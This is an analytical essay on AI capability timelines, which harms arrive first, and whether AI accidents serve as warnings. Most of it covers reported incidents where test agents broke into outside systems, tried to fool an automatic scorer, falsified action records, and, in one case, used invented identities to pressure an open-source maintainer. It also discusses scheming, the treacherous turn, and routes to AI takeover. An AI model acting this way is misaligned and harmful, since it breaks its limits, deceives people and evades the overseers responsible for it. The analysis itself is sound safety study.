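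The pace has been less consistent. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. AI's contribution to research was one of the areas behind schedule, but by November it was five months ahead, according to Lifland and colleagues. The scenario predicts only nine months between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence, and nothing that has happened yet tests that prediction.

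### People and numbers as substitutes for strategy

An AI does not need strategic skill if a person supplies it. *AI 2027* describes an early agent as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and people already manage AI this way in much real work. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis and redirected the search for a proof. A criminal gang or an intelligence service can choose the victim and leave the break-in to a model. Misuse therefore becomes a threat once AI is skilled enough to be worth directing, and its lag in strategic skill offers almost no protection.

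The gap matters more for an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, because it has no human strategist on its side, though it could try to hire or persuade one. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of a Rubik's Cube, which an AI doesn't have to be able to solve if it can pay someone who can. Strategy is harder to buy, because anyone can see that a cube is solved, but an AI that is bad at judging plans will also be bad at judging which strategists to hire.

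Many attempts can also make up for bad judgement. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Hacking suits repeated attempts because each one takes few resources, most failures do the attacker little harm, and the attacker knows at once when one has worked. In *AI 2027*, a model slightly worse than the best human hackers is a military asset because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.

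The formula is much less useful for politics. Nobody can attempt a coup 300 times, and the first failure puts every later target on guard. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. If there is a 50% chance that all the copies make the same fatal error about the opponent, adding more copies cannot raise the chance of success above 50%.

Speed helps in more situations than numbers do. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person gets 50 days of thought for every day its opponent has, so it can consider many more replies. It cannot learn facts that are not yet available, so its advantage is greatest in a crisis where both sides have the information they need but too little time.

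Narrow training may also make up for weak strategy in some jobs. In the forum discussion *Maybe we could call this something like “Strategic Determinism”*, one commenter argues that an AI trained intensively on coding would gain little from being a better strategist, because building a large program mostly requires remembering a lot of context and making sound decisions about software design. If that is true of enough of the economy, companies could give AI a great deal of responsibility, and perhaps money, before it is any good at open-ended strategy.

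### Strategy before general intelligence

The essay on strategically superhuman agents argues that strategy need not be the last ability to arrive, and that AI could compete with leaders before it can do everything else. Many skills are irrelevant to power, and some of these may be harder to build than strategy. AI may be running election campaigns while robots are still clumsy with laundry. Patel complains that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job, but being bad at editing would not stop an AI from being good at diplomacy.

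Strategic ability may also improve because companies want to sell it. The essay's author is especially afraid of attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs demand strategic skill. A commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* thinks strategic competence will improve whether or not anyone aims for it, because it fits the current direction of AI development. Andon Labs' shops are a small step toward AI chief executives, although their results suggest that a competent one is not imminent.

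Human strategists will meanwhile improve too, partly by using AI. One commenter on the essay suggested that this might keep people ahead indefinitely. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but was not hopeful, because an AI could copy most of the tools and methods that help people, except changes to people themselves, such as brain implants. In practice, people's lead would depend on whether they could control which AI systems had access to money, staff and the best advisory models.

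If AI masters strategy before it becomes fully general, forecasts of AGI or full automation are too late to serve as deadlines. Someone could accept Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation and still expect an AI to outmanoeuvre governments several years earlier. That AI might still fail at ordinary jobs, which would make its strategic ability easier to dismiss.

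## Which harms come first

People can supply the strategy that AI lacks, so a long gap between AI's technical and strategic skill delays only the harms that an AI would have to plan by itself. A harm becomes possible under human direction once AI has enough technical skill for it, while an AI acting alone needs both enough technical skill and enough strategic skill. In an invented example, AI gains the technical skill in year 3 and the strategic skill in year 8. A gang using AI could do the harm five years before an AI could do it alone.

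| Harm | Technical skill needed | Strategic skill needed | Can a person supply the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Modest, because many victims leave known weaknesses open | Little | Yes |
| Accidents by agents | Enough to get past the limits of a task | None, because nobody plans the harm | Not needed |
| Espionage | Moderate to high | Some, to pick targets and stay unnoticed | Yes, an intelligence service |
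| Attacks on infrastructure | High, because industrial equipment is specialised | A good deal, to time the attack and survive retaliation | Yes, usually a government |
| Broken encryption | Very high, because it takes new mathematics | Little | Yes |
| Concealed bid for power by an AI | Very high | Very high, against people who may be looking for it | No, unless the AI recruits or deceives them |

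Cybercrime should come early because criminals can make up for an AI's poor judgement by running many attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a full AI attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65 early in 2026. If a successful attack earned £10,000, an invented figure, a criminal would profit if more than about one attempt in 150 worked. Accidents should also come early, since they require only a capable agent, loose limits on what it may do, and many runs.

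Broken encryption is the hardest harm to place in this order because it depends on a single discovery. Claude's attack on lattice cryptography did not break the US standards, and we can't predict from it when a more damaging attack will follow.

These are the earliest possible dates, because an attacker also needs a motive and access to a good model. Companies put safeguards on their best models, and comparable open-weight models come out months later. A well-funded state may therefore use AI for espionage before ordinary criminals use it for theft, even though espionage is harder.

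### People who attack with AI

Until 2025, attackers mostly used language models for help with writing phishing messages and malware, translating, and researching targets. Woodward and Rogoyski see a turning point in a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them.

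The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. The human operators set the strategy and stepped in at a few decision points. They also had to check the results by hand, because the model exaggerated some findings and invented others. The estimate measures only the amount of work, so the remaining 10–20% may have included most of the important decisions.

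A second confirmed case followed within months. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that an unidentified attacker had used Claude against Mexican government agencies for about a month. Gambit Security, which found the attacker's conversations with Claude, said the attacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the agencies denied that their systems were breached, so the use of AI is better established than the extent of the theft.

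The evidence for the wave of attacks in autumn 2026 is broader but less exact. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

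One possible cause is the release of Kimi K3, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment in which K3 completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. The rise began a few weeks later, which fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that attackers used K3 in particular.

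Japan's figures are more dramatic but are weaker evidence about AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. That is roughly eight times the spring daily rate. Many of these attacks are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts breaches of every kind. A single flaw in widely used software could also cause a jump like this.

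On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning suggests that attacks on infrastructure may come sooner, but a campaign can target a sector without damaging it. Hospitals and banks usually count as critical infrastructure, so an attack on one of these sectors may be ordinary theft from office computers.

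This record fits the table reasonably well. Espionage using AI came to light before the broad rise in attacks, probably because access and funding mattered more than the difficulty of the job. In the two confirmed cases, people chose the targets.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The accidents happened in the summer between the first espionage case and the autumn wave. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent must use a named flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, and was running them without the safeguards it uses in its products.

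OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give the sequence:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in a shared software store, asking whether other agents had a file it needed.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking exercises and advised that the tests could continue.
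- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board in the same store.
- On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake. Over the next three days, agents used these and previously unknown flaws to break into the company's systems.
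- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and announced its own involvement two days later.

OpenAI thus missed several chances to stop the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

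For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did during the week of the attack. Around 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

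### Why the agents attacked

Many of the exercises were impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. An agent that couldn't solve its exercise, had a large budget left and rarely gave up began to look for other ways to pass.

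METR found that within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool that scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. Early news reports had said that the agents were stealing the answers, but of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as one of their reasons.

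OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. According to OpenAI, the operation did not improve their scores.

OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a high reward, which illustrates a familiar weakness of automatic checks. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also trains models to cooperate through an approved tool, and believes that this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone.

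Careless supervision was the other cause of the breach. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

### More tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests is still likely to have accidents, although the six runs were not independent because they shared a setup mistake.

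The mistake was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when in fact the connection was open. Claude used only basic techniques, but the three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems, and carried on.
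- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It later concluded that this target was real and stopped.

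Anthropic regards these more as operational failures than as failures of the models' aims. That seems fair for the early part of each run, when Claude had good reason to trust what Anthropic had told it. It is much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it knew better. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Other accidents of this kind could easily have gone unnoticed.

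Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. Digital Health Insights reports that one of Meta's models breached an outside company during a test.

AISI's accident was different because its agent targeted a person. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. It ran one set of hacking tests 122 times between 25 and 28 July. Cyber Daily reports 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

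In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another name, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

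The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that AISI considers the deception a by-product of the agent's attempt to complete its task. The episode is more informative about strategy than the simulated version with GPT-6 Astra, in which AI models played the developers, because here the agent faced a real person with a reason to be careful. It failed to get its code accepted, but this is only one failure, and a tired or careless maintainer might have accepted the code.

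OpenAI's agents were more restrained on this point. One could have emailed the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent complied. Both were, though, using a computer that agents had already broken into.

### Organisation without much judgement

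The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of what a large group of agents does over several days without human direction. Much of what the agents did looks like competent management. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with the same exercise and a larger budget. While active, the successor issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

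The agents also invented rules as they needed them. They claimed ownership of shared files, announced pauses and vetoes, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posed as another. In one case, a file that a team relied on disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner thanked it.

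Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own run or make them fail, so that the group could learn how the scorer worked. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time.

The quality of the decisions was much lower:

- The largest projects were meant to defeat a check that did not exist.
- Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. METR's analysis classed 44 of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour as partly exploring on the off chance.
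- They got in each other's way. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked a queue that others needed.
- One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead.
- Another saw two waves of computer restarts, assumed that the next would follow after the same interval, and persuaded others to hurry. The wave didn't come.

Their central mistake was more understandable than it looks. The published version of ExploitGym does include the check, and an agent could not report whether it had passed because its run ended when it submitted an answer. Some volunteers left behind programs to send that information to the board, but the most successful revealed only the start of the command that ran the scorer. At least one agent weighed the odds well, dropping a further trick because it estimated that the risk outweighed the benefit.

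Even so, the group does not seem to have considered what would happen once people noticed. Hugging Face locked the agents out. OpenAI encrypted the research model, barred its researchers from using it and delayed its largest training runs. This would be a terrible result for agents with any aim beyond the current exercise.

These events show great technical skill and the beginnings of organisation, but organisation is only one part of strategy. The agents could form a coalition unusually easily because nearly all were copies of one model and most had the same goal. They didn't have to bargain with rivals or detect many lies, and OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. For example, one agent hesitated to attack Hugging Face because it had no permission. A second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

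The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they suspect it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

Misuse of such groups could be worse than the accident, because a human leader can supply the judgement the agents lack. A criminal directing 700 agents would choose a goal worth pursuing and stop projects that led nowhere. OpenAI expects attackers to refine such groups and use them deliberately, and calls this a credible near-term threat.

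### Score-seeking and scheming

Researchers at Redwood Research think the attack roughly fits a pattern called score-seeking, in which a model tries to get a high score from whatever grades its current task, regardless of instructions or side effects. They distinguish this from scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers to pursue a long-run goal.

| | Score-seeking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
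| What the model pursues | A high score on the current task | A goal that outlasts the task |
| Whom it tries to deceive | The grader | Its developers, throughout training and use |
| If people find out afterwards | It matters little to the model | It may ruin the plan |
| If asked to monitor another copy | It would probably report cheating, if reports score well | It may cover for the copy |

Most of the evidence supports the first column. METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a false entry. The false entries it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about falsification concerned the automatic scorer. They very rarely discussed hiding from people. They also left tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's own systems, which a competent schemer would avoid.

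The sacrifices are harder to explain, because a model that sought only its own score would not give it up for others. But many of the volunteers had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. Training in cooperation may explain the rest. The Redwood researchers note that score-seeking agents might protect each other if their training had rewarded teamwork. They could not tell from the incident whether the research model would have reported its copies or covered for them, and this is one of the most important questions left open.

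The distinction also depends on the investigators' ability to find deception. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but says it could not rule them out.

Being caught afterwards doesn't deter score-seekers, so they will probably cause more visible accidents before they cause a catastrophe, whereas a schemer would behave well until it could win. The Redwood researchers therefore consider score-seekers somewhat less worrying than schemers, but not safe. For a sufficiently capable score-seeker, the most reliable way to keep its score high might be to take control away from the people who set it. It would need to be more capable than a schemer to become this dangerous.

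Companies also risk turning visible cheating into hidden cheating. If a developer penalises only the cheating it notices, a score-seeking model can learn which tricks get penalised and keep using the others, until after enough rounds only the best-hidden misbehaviour remains.

### The sceptical reading

Some experts think talk of "rogue" AI is misleading. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that ExploitGym exists to test whether AI tools can get around restrictions and break into servers, so nobody should be surprised that they did. He blames OpenAI for letting unpredictable software carry out its own plans with too few controls. Alan Woodward, quoted in Scientific American, says of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He and Rogoyski add that calling the models rogue shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate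 the test.

The sceptics have a good case about OpenAI's responsibility. The company ran the tests without its usual monitoring and restarted them after a serious break-in to its own software store. It later found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. Nothing in the investigation suggests malice, and what happened can be explained without a new desire for power.

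But when Newport wrote, OpenAI and METR had not yet published their August reports, and the known facts suggested a plan to steal answers. METR found that agents had been instructed to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part. Another agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

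The models did what they expected the test to reward, not what they were told to do, and they used habits that earlier training had rewarded. The test gave them nothing for it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" in the limited sense of behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* goes further and argues that what the sceptics describe is itself the danger. In the best-known thought experiment in AI safety, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, and it too is only pursuing the goal it was given. On this view, an AI can do great harm without malice if its goal leaves out what people care about and it has the ability to pursue that goal.

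The two sides disagree more about what will happen with stronger models than about what happened in July. If isolation and monitoring improve as quickly as models' ability to break out, Newport's reading will hold up well, and such accidents will remain expensive engineering failures. If that ability improves faster than companies' ability to contain the models, it won't matter much that the original goal was only to pass a test.

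### From an accident to a bid for power

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the last row of the table is close. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) compares the attack with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. Cotra writes that, with that cheating as the starting point, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

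In the route Cotra has in mind, agents first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers. Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of this by about February 2027. The agents then weaken the systems that might detect the operation and draw newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the company builds its next models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models too.

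OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, so they had some of the technical means for the first step, but they didn't hide well enough to keep OpenAI from detecting them the same day. Cotra agrees that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, but thinks they easily could have done so if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. This claim is the weakest part of the argument, because fooling investigators for months requires predicting what they will check and keeping hundreds of agents quiet, and these agents couldn't reliably get each other to pause.

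Cotra's route does need less strategic skill than a direct contest with a government, because the company would supply the computers, the better models and eventually the authority, all for ordinary commercial reasons. The company would be making decisions that the AI could not yet make well for itself, as a criminal does when choosing the victim, but it would not know whom it was helping.

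## When an early harm works as a warning

The order in which AI gains abilities matters for safety mainly because it affects whether people get an early warning. If technical skill comes before strategic skill, the first AI systems to act against people's wishes will probably act too early and get caught. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, they left tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's own computers. A better strategist would wait until it could win, and people might see nothing wrong until then.

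### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Suppose an AI has an aim that its developers would reject. If it pursued that aim openly while they could still switch it off or retrain it, they would stop it. It does better by cooperating and passing its tests, and its developers then give it more computers and authority. It acts on its real aim only when nobody can stop it. Until then it behaves just as a safe AI would, so a long record of good behaviour doesn't show whether the AI is safe.

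An AI needs strategic skill to wait for the right moment to strike. It has to work out that people are watching, compare its strength with theirs, and give up small gains in the meantime. A model that could break into almost any server but misjudged how governments would react might strike long before it was strong enough to succeed. Uneven abilities make this mistake more likely, because an AI that is superhuman at one task may overestimate itself at others.

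Good strategists may sometimes act early too. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model might expect to be retrained, and to lose its present aims, long before it was strong enough to win. It would then be better off taking a small chance of winning now than waiting and having none, and if the attempt failed, it would still alert people.

### A model of failed attempts

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the AI's judgement. Let p be the chance that one attempt to seize power succeeds, and v the chance that people notice a failed attempt. The AI keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody notices.

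Each attempt can end in success, with probability p, or in a noticed failure, with probability (1 − p)v. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI tries again. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so they drop out:

chance of a noticed failure before the first success = (1 − p)v / [p + (1 − p)v]

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | v = 0.05 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | 49% | 90% | 94% |
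| p = 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 47% |
| p = 0.9 | 0.6% | 5% | 9% |

With v at 0.5, people almost always get a warning from an AI that succeeds one time in 20, but almost never from one that succeeds nine times in ten. Patience raises p, because a patient AI acts only when its chances are good, and skill at concealment lowers v. An AI that improved in both ways could reduce the chance of a warning from 90% (middle of the top row) to less than 1% (left of the bottom row).

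Better monitoring raises v, which helps much more while AI is still bad at strategy. Raising v from 0.05 to 0.5 adds about 42 percentage points in the top row and fewer than five in the bottom row.

Several assumptions carry these results:

- The AI keeps trying. If it makes only one attempt, with p at 0.05 and v at 0.5, the chance of a noticed failure is about 48% instead of 90%.
- It learns nothing from failure. If p rose from 0.05 to 0.5 and then to 0.9 after successive unnoticed failures, the chance of a warning would fall from 90% to 60%.
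- Success is final. That is true of a takeover but not of smaller harms. An AI that tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money would have succeeded, and people would still find out.
- Somebody who notices a failure also understands it and acts. If people responded adequately to only one noticed failure in five, the 90% would shrink to 18%.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and most of the debate about warnings is about whether people would respond.

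### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, advocates of a halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions that an event should meet to produce an effective response. Their cases included an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water. The right-hand column applies their reasoning to such attacks.

| Condition | Meaning | Attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
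| Likely | The event can plausibly happen | Met, since such attacks happened before AI agents existed |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger catastrophe | Probably met, if hacking skill comes early |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Met if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive within a short time | Doubtful, because attacks get worse gradually |
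| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Doubtful, after years of predictions |
| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Fairly easy to meet |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, because defenders will want AI too |
| Response available | Somebody has a policy ready and the standing to promote it | Depends on preparation more than on the attack |

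The sophistication of a cyberattack has little effect on how strongly the public reacts to it. In 2015, hackers used a sophisticated attack to cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In a cruder attack in 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol. A sophisticated attack by an AI could therefore make less of an impression on the public than a crude one.

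The main reason to doubt that hacking would work as a warning is that people could gradually get used to it. If attacks become slightly more frequent and damaging each month, each one will seem unremarkable compared with the last. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 came after at least two publicly known cases of espionage and theft. To surprise anyone now, an attack would have to do exceptional damage or show that AI could do something people had thought impossible.

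Even a shocking attack might lead to more spending on AI, because the obvious defence against fast automated attackers is fast automated defenders. When Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign that used Claude, it argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence. That may well be correct, but it turns evidence that AI is dangerous into a reason to buy more of it. The argument would lose its appeal if attackers kept getting through anyway. If a hostile government attacked during a wider crisis, people would direct most of their anger at that government rather than at AI.

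Hacking is easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic, because experts may never agree on a pandemic's origin. Investigators can recognise AI by how fast an attacker writes code, and a developer can check its own records. But a warning can still fail if the cause takes too long to establish. One campaigner imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and lets several thousand patients die to reduce costs and suffering. The first hospital blames a power cut, the second a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

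Accidents meet different conditions than attacks do. The Hugging Face incident fully met the attribution condition, because OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, and it surprised many people. But it was much less visceral, because hardly anyone outside the two companies felt any effect.

If all eight conditions were necessary and independent, and an event had a 70% chance of meeting each, it would meet them all only about 6% of the time. That figure is too pessimistic, because the conditions tend to occur together and some are helpful but not necessary. The people who proposed them also accept that several smaller events and imperfect policies might add up to an adequate response. The list is more useful for spotting how a particular warning could fail than for predicting whether any warning will succeed.

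### The wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people should not count on warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt and leave people time to stop it. They conclude that any disaster people survive will come from a much weaker AI, and that people may draw lessons from it that apply only to weak AI.

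Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could answer that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say the model was too stupid to detect the trick, and that the solution is a more intelligent one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to the warning signs. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early signs look minor. They predict that when models try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news", and that people will still see such attempts as an old story when one succeeds.

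Their argument is convincing for an AI that is good at everything, but it leaves out the kind of AI the forecast describes. There could be systems between a clumsy chatbot and an unbeatable opponent that are superb at hacking but poor at judging people. Such an AI could do enough damage to frighten governments and still lose. If it had plainly been trying to escape human control, the damage would be harder to dismiss as the result of people misusing a tool.

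Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They understood every component, so they could redesign the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it.

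Others compare AI with aviation, where safety improves because investigators study each crash in detail. On this view, accidents are useful because they give engineers real failures to study, whether or not they frighten politicians. The Hugging Face investigations fall between the two comparisons. They identified impossible exercises, missing monitoring and habits that training had rewarded, all of which a company can correct. But nobody traced the behaviour to particular parts of the network the way NASA did with the wiring.

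### COVID-19 and Three Mile Island

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares had tested his pessimism against the COVID-19 pandemic, which he had advised colleagues to treat as a practice run for AI. Governments came nowhere near a global ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. Yet the pandemic killed millions and seemed an ideal occasion to restrict such work, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory. Few researchers do this work, and no large industry depends on it. Soares concluded that governments would do worse with AI, where the money behind rapid development is enormous and the argument for danger is more abstract.

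*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* compares AI with nuclear power instead. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the essay argues that the regulation that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. People mostly see a pandemic as a natural event, so they have nobody to punish. After a nuclear accident they can punish the operator and the industry, and after an AI disaster they could punish a large technology company. The essay predicts a response like the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with some foolish measures and a great deal of new government power.

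The comparison with nuclear power is the better one for an accident that a company admits. It fits less well when a criminal uses an open-weight model, because the developer, the person who modified the model and the attacker can all blame each other. Replies to the essay raise other doubts. A large disaster might bring strong rules, but small disasters from weaker systems are more likely and might not bring them. The public might also decide that narrow AI was the real problem. Nuclear regulation fell mainly on civilian power and did not stop governments from building weapons, so an AI disaster might likewise lead to restrictions on the public while military and secret projects continued.

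Governments have sometimes acted on warnings, or even in advance. One critic in the EA Forum discussion of Soares's post gives the examples of fixing computers before the year 2000, American funding to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and tracking asteroids. The critic suggests that governments respond better when a threat could affect decision-makers personally, arrives at a definite time and has a ready solution. Soares's defenders reply that AI is a harder problem than any of these. Unlike an asteroid, AI also earns companies money, which gives them a reason to lobby for its development.

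COVID-19 is a single case, and its lesson depends on what counts as a response. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks but did little afterwards to prevent the next pandemic. The United States dropped a proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending plan, although it approved smaller sums. An AI disaster might similarly bring a dramatic emergency response but little lasting change.

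### Deciding in advance what counts

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern objects that the idea of a warning shot is circular. A warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people apply the label only to events that have already convinced them. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore promising only to take it seriously once they are convinced.

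Gwern's example is Sydney, the personality of a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023. Sydney threatened users but couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny and made memes about them. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people can always take it as proof of safety. Gwern points out that some people take the Cold War's near misses as evidence that nuclear war was never likely. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that workers had seen a fault many times and come to regard it as normal because nothing happened.

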